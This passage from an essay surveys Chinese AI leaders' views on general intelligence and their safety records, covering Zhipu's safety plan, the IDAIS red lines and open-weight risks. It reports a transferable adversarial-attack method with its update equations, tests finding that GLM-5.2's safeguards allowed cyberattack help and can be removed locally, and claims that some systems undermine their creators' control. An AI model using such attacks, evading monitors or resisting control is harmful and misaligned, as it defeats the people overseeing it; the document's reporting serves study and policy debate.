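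Yao also thinks that context, meaning the information a model has about its user or company, now gives a developer its main advantage. His example was asking what to eat today. A more powerful model hardly improves the answer, but it helps a lot to know that the weather is cold, where the user is and what their spouse likes. This view is convenient for someone at Tencent, which has WeChat's users and many products. It is also plausible for everyday questions, but much less so for Tang's relativity test.

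In January, Yao was optimistic that a Chinese company could join the world's top tier within three to five years (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). He still thought OpenAI was the most likely source of the next paradigm, and he saw three obstacles for China. One is computing. China has plenty of electricity, but it cannot make enough advanced chips without better lithography machines, which print the circuits, and its chip software is weak. Another is that American businesses are more willing than Chinese ones to pay for AI, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad.

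The obstacle he stressed most was the shortage of researchers willing to bet on unproven ideas, such as ways to give models long-term memory. Lin Junyang, then at Qwen, gave a practical reason for this caution. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said his team needed most of its computing power just to deliver what it had already promised. So more chips might make Chinese researchers bolder.

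At the June conference, Yao said he wanted to build a lasting AGI organisation in China, but he gave no date for AGI. 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) reports that he described the organisation as a balanced triangle of solid pre-training and post-training, useful products, and research into new paradigms. Deng's *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (2026) reports that he compared AI to the personal computer in the 1970s and called it a long-term game.

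### Zhu Jun's five levels

For Zhu, general intelligence means repeatedly understanding the present state of the world, imagining what would follow from different actions, acting, and using the result to correct that understanding. A person learning to ride a bicycle does much the same when she feels it tip, predicts what turning the handlebars will do, turns them and adjusts.

Zhu and his team set out five levels of world model in *General World Models from First-Principles* (2026). 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026) explains them using the example of a glass pushed to the edge of a table.

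| Level | What the model does | With the glass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generates a world | Shows it falling and shattering |
| 2 | Responds to a user | Continues the scene when the user changes the viewpoint or the push |
| 3 | Acts in the world | Judges whether a robot's hand can reach it in time, and moves the hand |
| 4 | Works autonomously | Notices the danger without being told, and changes its approach after a miss |
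| 5 | Organises others | Decides which robot catches it and which ones clear the way |

The team thinks existing systems have reached the first three levels. The upper two remain open problems, mainly because models lack lasting memory, a firm grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to keep learning while they work.

Getting from the first level to the third depends partly on data. The internet has an enormous amount of video, which can teach a model that dropped glasses fall. But video rarely records how hard someone pushed, so it is a poor guide to what a gentler push would have done. Robot recordings link each action to its result, but they are expensive, and what a model learns from one robot may not suit another. Zhu therefore arranges the data as a pyramid, with internet video at the bottom, recordings of people doing things in the middle, and a small amount of robot data at the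 top.

His team trained Motus2, its recent robot model, on about 130,000 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint. The robot recordings and the data matching human movements to robot ones together came to little more than 100 hours. The model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and scores those results against the goal. After the robot acts, the model trains on both successes and failures. A separate touch component makes small corrections once the robot is in contact with an object.

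机器之心 places Motus2 between levels 3 and 4. It can learn from its own results, which points towards level 4, but it does not yet set its own goals or have lasting memory, and the tests so far have mostly covered particular robots and handling tasks. Zhu's team also wrote the scale, and there is no standard test to check it against. Cao Xiuying cites a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence survey of 102 benchmarks in this and related fields, which found that some benchmark builders were competing on their own tests.

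### Zhang Xiangyu and the limits of depth

StepFun released Step 5 on 1 December 2026 and within a week published a conversation in which Zhang reviewed the model's design with Tsinghua students and teachers. *反思“窄而深”* (郑欣蔚, 2026) reports that Step 5 has about 600 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. Its network is "narrow and deep", with many relatively small layers.

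Zhang chose this shape to save tokens. When a model reasons in writing, every token requires another pass through the network. In theory, a deeper network can do more reasoning in each pass and so write fewer tokens. Step 5 did use 53 per cent fewer output tokens per task than its preview version and cost 36 per cent less per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

But Zhang said that much of the saving came from better post-training data, and that there is no clear causal evidence that extra layers save tokens. Testing that would require two models that differ in depth but are alike in size and training, so a comparison with the preview version is not enough. Zhang made his name with ResNet, which made very deep networks trainable, but he added that stacking more layers had not really solved reasoning over many steps. For the next model he is considering a loop, in which the network repeats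 part of its computation, with training signals at intermediate stages to teach it to use the extra depth.

Zhang also doubts that code is the final way to represent the world. He said that code is one way to describe physical things, but that the human brain clearly does not understand the world by coding. He believes there is a more basic representation that a model could learn more easily.

### Are language and code enough?

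The range of things language models can already do is the best evidence that language and code are enough. Every task on Yao's list takes place on a screen, and the same general method handles them all. Code also offers a route to Tang's third step, because a model that writes good training code can help build its successor. None of Tang's three steps requires sight or touch, but in January he made combining sight, sound and touch a priority for 2026, and said that AI needed this ability for long tasks and for entering the physical world.

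Zhu told Cao that language models have no real grasp of weight, hardness and collisions, because they learn about them mainly from descriptions. Motus2 shows that video and a little robot data can produce useful physical skills, at least in a narrow set of tasks. The latest world model from AMI Labs, the company chaired by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, also provides some evidence for Zhu's view. It raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 per cent. But a simulated maze is much simpler than a kitchen, and neither result shows that a language model could not learn the same things.

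I find Lin's argument at AGI-Next stronger, because it applies even to purely intellectual work.

He said software can propose a new drug, but someone still has to run the experiment, mostly by hand. An agent that could run its own experiments would learn from the results. Tang's letter gives designing a new cancer drug as an example of a grand goal, but reasoning can't replace the trials that show whether the drug works. Relativity supports Tang's side better, since Einstein worked it out on paper, though he relied on measurements that other people had made.

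Part of the dispute is about definitions. Tang's standard requires original ideas, while the other side's requires physical skills such as catching a glass, and a system could have either ability without the other. In practice the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Zhu told Cao that neither language models nor world models would reach general intelligence alone, and that the two would have to merge. Yao counts robotics among the large markets that nobody has yet filled.

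The companies are also hedging. In December StepFun was advertising for robotics researchers, and 郑欣蔚 reports that MiniMax and Moonshot were recruiting them too. StepFun plans to start with physics simulations and agents that write control programs for robots, so for now it is approaching robotics through code.

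## What have they said and done about AI safety?

Tang Jie has signed two international appeals about the dangers of advanced AI and written a safety plan for Zhipu. Zhu Jun's research group has studied how models fail since at least 2018. For Yao Shunyu, Zhang Xiangyu and Wang Haifeng, the strongest evidence is which statements they did not sign and what their companies have done.

### Tang Jie's fourth priority

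In his 11 July 2026 letter to Zhipu's staff, Tang set four priorities for the next two years. Three match his steps towards AGI: very long tasks, groups of agents that run themselves, and models that train themselves. The fourth is safety, and in 36Kr's text of the letter he calls it the one he most wants to stress. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) links safety to the other three, explaining that a model that works for weeks can keep repeating a mistake, agents that work together can amplify each other's errors, and developers may not understand the decisions of a model that trained itself.

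Tang rejects safety "patches" that a developer adds from outside. He wants Zhipu to write human ethics, social norms and the country's laws into the model's "value function" as axioms. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from a given situation, so he presumably means that training should reward conduct that respects these rules. That is a sensible aim, but calling the rules axioms overstates how reliably a model would follow them. A model learns tendencies from examples and rewards, and those tendencies can fail in situations that training did not cover. Ethics, social norms and laws also sometimes conflict, and Tang does not say which should take priority.

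He also plans to put resources "on the order of ten billion" into mechanistic interpretability, hoping to trace a model's decisions to its artificial neurons. He gives no currency, but ten billion yuan or Hong Kong dollars would be about twice what Zhipu raised when it listed in January. The "resources" may include computing power that Zhipu would have bought anyway. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". If Zhipu's researchers found the neurons behind a model's deception, they would still have to correct it and check that the correction had worked.

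Tang wrote that work on superintelligence and superalignment must advance together. He noted that foreign companies had held back the full release of their most advanced models because of the risks. He argued that once a technology can change the course of civilisation, safety is a condition of its survival. He did not say what Zhipu would do if alignment fell behind. He ended the letter by calling anything short of the summit a failure, which would make it awkward to pause.

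### Self-training, open weights and the share sale

Tang's third priority is in tension with his fourth. He wants systems to restructure their own code inside a secure sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that progress no longer depends on how fast human engineers work. A sandbox can keep an unfinished system away from the internet and the company's other machines, but it offers no protection after release, and the released model will keep any changes that no engineer understands. Interpretability research might detect those changes, but only if it is good enough by then.

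Tang had already endorsed limits on this kind of work. In Venice in September 2024, he signed the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, produced by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. It would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross "red lines" such as those agreed in Beijing that March. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists the five Beijing lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. Zhipu might avoid crossing the first line if its engineers approved every change a model made to itself. But Tang wants the model to improve quickly, and the faster it improves, the less time they have to check.

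Tang defends open weights by arguing that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and supervising in public, not from closed technology. He has a point, since outside researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings in full, and publishing them could help the interpretability research he wants to fund. Defenders benefit too, because a small company can use a cheap open model to look for flaws in its own software.

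Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak (talk out of its refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models, and harder to hijack when working as an agent. But people who run it on their own machines can get round the safeguards altogether. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but this last weakness affects American open-weight models just as much.

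Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the general case against open weights since 2023. As 字母榜 summarises it, a company can switch off a closed model, repair it and trace people who misuse it, but can do none of this once the weights are public. The scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, took a more moderate position. In their statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they recommended that developers be required to test a model and delay its wider release if its hacking ability exceeds set thresholds. They thought this especially important for open weights. They also suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the pre-training data, one of the few protections that might still work after the weights are published.

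Shared scrutiny works best for ordinary faults, which Zhipu can fix in the next version. It helps much less with dangerous capabilities, because people can still use the old version.

On 9 July, two days before the letter, Zhipu announced a share sale to raise about HK$31.4 billion after costs. According to 字母榜, the company plans to spend all of it by the end of 2027 on three things: core research and computing infrastructure, commercial expansion and acquisitions, and working capital and the company's finances. These headings don't mention safety or Tang's promise, though interpretability could count as core research. Ten billion would be roughly a third of the proceeds, so Zhipu could afford to keep the promise.

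### Zhu Jun and the study of how models fail

Zhu lists adversarial robustness among his research interests in his GESDA profile. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. For example, an attacker might make changes too small to notice to the pixels in a photograph of a cat, causing the model to label it a lorry.

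Zhu supervised the doctorate of Dong Yinpeng, now an assistant professor at Tsinghua, who worked on both attacks and defences. Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG* page gives pride of place to the Momentum Iterative Method, which dates from 2018, when he was still a doctoral student. The attacker often cannot see inside the target model, so they practise on a model of their own. They measure its error, J, on a picture x, and then repeat two small steps:

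g ← μg + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x ← x + α · sign(g)

Here ∇J is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the error fastest, and dividing by its size stops any one step from dominating. The running total, g, carries over earlier directions with a weight of μ, and α sets how far each pixel moves. A single direction may depend on a quirk of the practice model, but the running total evens out such quirks, so the finished picture is more likely to fool a different model too. According to Tsinghua, this work later defeated commercial models including GPT-4o and Gemini, and OpenAI used it to test the robustness of o1.

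Dong also helped to build tests for other developers' models. ARES (2020) measures how well image classifiers withstand attacks. MultiTrust (2024) tests models that handle both images and text for truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. T2VSafetyBench (2024) tests models that turn text into video, the kind ShengShu sells. A method from 2025 makes a model safer by having it reason before it answers, and Tsinghua reports that it has been applied to DeepSeek-R1. Dong had finished his doctorate by 2022, so Zhu's influence is clearest in the earlier work.

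Most of this research addresses reliability and misuse. It tests whether a model makes mistakes when someone tampers with its input, and whether it helps users it should refuse. Loss of control is a different problem, in which a system might understand its instructions perfectly and still work against the people who gave them. A benchmark of altered pictures would not detect this. The research still matters for control because developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and a monitor that is easy to fool is unreliable.

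Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua pioneer who worked with Zhu, uses "control" more broadly. In a 2022 speech quoted in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while machine intelligence is still rudimentary. By this standard, a network that mistakes a cat for a lorry is already out of control. Zhu's group has worked on this problem for years, but it is different from the deception and power seeking covered by the IDAIS red lines.

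Zhu's role at RealAI, a company that sells security technology for AI systems, is uncertain. A 2024 copy of his entry in Baidu Baike, a user-edited encyclopedia, lists him as RealAI's chief scientist, but in a list of posts that begins with "formerly". The entry also lists a paper he wrote with a Tian Tian, which is the name of RealAI's chief executive. Logogram names Zhang Bo as chief scientist. Zhu has probably had a senior scientific role at RealAI, but it is unclear whether he still has any post there. RealAI's Tian has signed two IDAIS statements, but these are not evidence of Zhu's views.

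### Who signed, and what silence can tell

Tang is the only one of the five leaders among the signatories of IDAIS's first four statements, according to its page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. He is also the only one of the five among the initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI, according to the appeal's *Individual Signatories* page.

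| Statement | Date | Main point | Signatories from the five leaders' companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | October 2023 | Countries should coordinate safety research and governance | None |
| IDAIS-Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu |
| IDAIS-Venice | September 2024 | Safety is a global public good | Tang Jie |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | July 2025 | Some systems already undermine their creators' efforts at control | Zhu Yibo of StepFun |
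| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 2025 | International limits on AI | Tang Jie, among the initial signatories |

StepFun's public involvement in safety has therefore come from people other than its chief scientist. Zhu Yibo, the CTO, put his name to the strongest claim in the table. In July 2026, StepFun agreed to set up a research institute for agents with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean, Andrew Yao, is a founder of IDAIS. ITBear's *阶跃星辰携手上海期智研究院* (2026) reports that Yao and StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, unveiled the new institute together, and does not mention Zhang Xiangyu.

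The new institute will study AI safety, as well as how to build networks of agents and design economic rules for them. Its founders published five questions for a world full of agents, including who may authorise an agent to act and who is responsible for the results. These are practical questions that arise even if every agent follows its instructions. StepFun is also offering researchers five years of full funding and encouraging work on the ethics and interpretability of agents. The research is still only planned, but Andrew Yao's record makes it more likely that the safety part will produce meaningful results.

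There is too little evidence to conclude that Zhang Xiangyu, Yao Shunyu and Wang Haifeng are unconcerned about AI safety. Each IDAIS statement has a few dozen signatories at most, many of them professors, and people who were not at the meeting had little opportunity to sign. Yao Shunyu is also an employee of a listed company whose president and founder may prefer to speak for it, whereas Tang founded his company and his allies control it. Wang no longer runs Baidu's foundation models, so a promise from him about their safety would carry less weight than one from Robin Li.

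Even what they do say can be hard to interpret. In January, Yao called imagination the bottleneck for models that teach themselves. He was talking about what holds progress back, so we can infer little from this about whether he worries about controlling such models.

Public statements about safety are imperfect evidence too, partly because of politics. Logogram argues that prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message when told to, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. The newsletter also says that some may talk about safety to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists. But it argues that such statements are probably not mainly a show for foreigners, since many come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Investors can be an audience as well. Tang's letter was partly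 for them, and a safety plan may reassure them.

### Zhou Bowen and Yang Zhilin

Zhou Bowen has made safety a much larger part of his public role. He is director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and previously worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. In July 2024 he proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) explains that short departures from the line are acceptable, but that development should not stay above or below it for long.

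The rule is hard to apply because safety and performance have no common unit, so anyone can change the angle by changing the scale. It also treats too much safety as a fault, which the Venice signatories did not. In practice, it is useful as an argument for spending more on safety, which Zhou's laboratory has done. Xinhua Silk Road reported that nearly a hundred large models had gone through the laboratory's security tests by August 2025, and Logogram considers its safety research among the best in China.

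Zhou, like Tang, wants developers to build safety in from the start. His laboratory presented its model SafeWork-R1 as an example of this. Logogram examined the model and found that its developers used a fairly standard method, training it on written chains of reasoning and then using reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. Zhipu may find it just as hard to turn its "axioms" into a training method that differs from other developers' methods.

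Zhou attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in 2025 but is not listed as a signatory. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists him as a member of its steering committee, serving in a personal capacity.

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin argued for continuing to develop AGI. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, he said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang was quoting an exchange with Kimi, his company's chatbot, though he evidently agreed with it. The argument is compatible with AGI being dangerous, but it rests on the assumption that the only choices are to continue or to give up for good. It leaves out what the London signatories asked for, which was to delay some releases while people test the models and repair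 the flaws.

### The Seoul commitments

Two years before Tang's letter, Zhipu was one of 16 companies to make a set of safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government, which secured the commitments together with South Korea, announced that the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, but Carnegie did not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest.

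The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will evaluate and manage severe risks. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists Zhipu among the companies that had not yet done so, along with France's Mistral and two Chinese start-ups that had since joined the commitments, MiniMax and 01.AI. Tencent, Baidu, StepFun and ShengShu are not on METR's list. Those four may still have made safety promises, because Chinese companies later made a separate industry pledge.

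The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the same month, gave Zhipu a D and placed it fifth of eight companies, just ahead of Meta. Zhipu had indicated it was working on a plan for existential risk. In the next edition (July 2026), the reviewers found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, but it still had not published a framework. They attributed its grade largely to Chinese regulation, and called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

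The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the reviewers could not take Tang's letter into account. A large interpretability programme would answer part of their criticism, but Tang did not mention a framework, set any level of risk at which Zhipu would stop, or name anyone with the power to block a release. The same edition reports that four American companies with published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Outsiders could tell because the original pledges were in writing.
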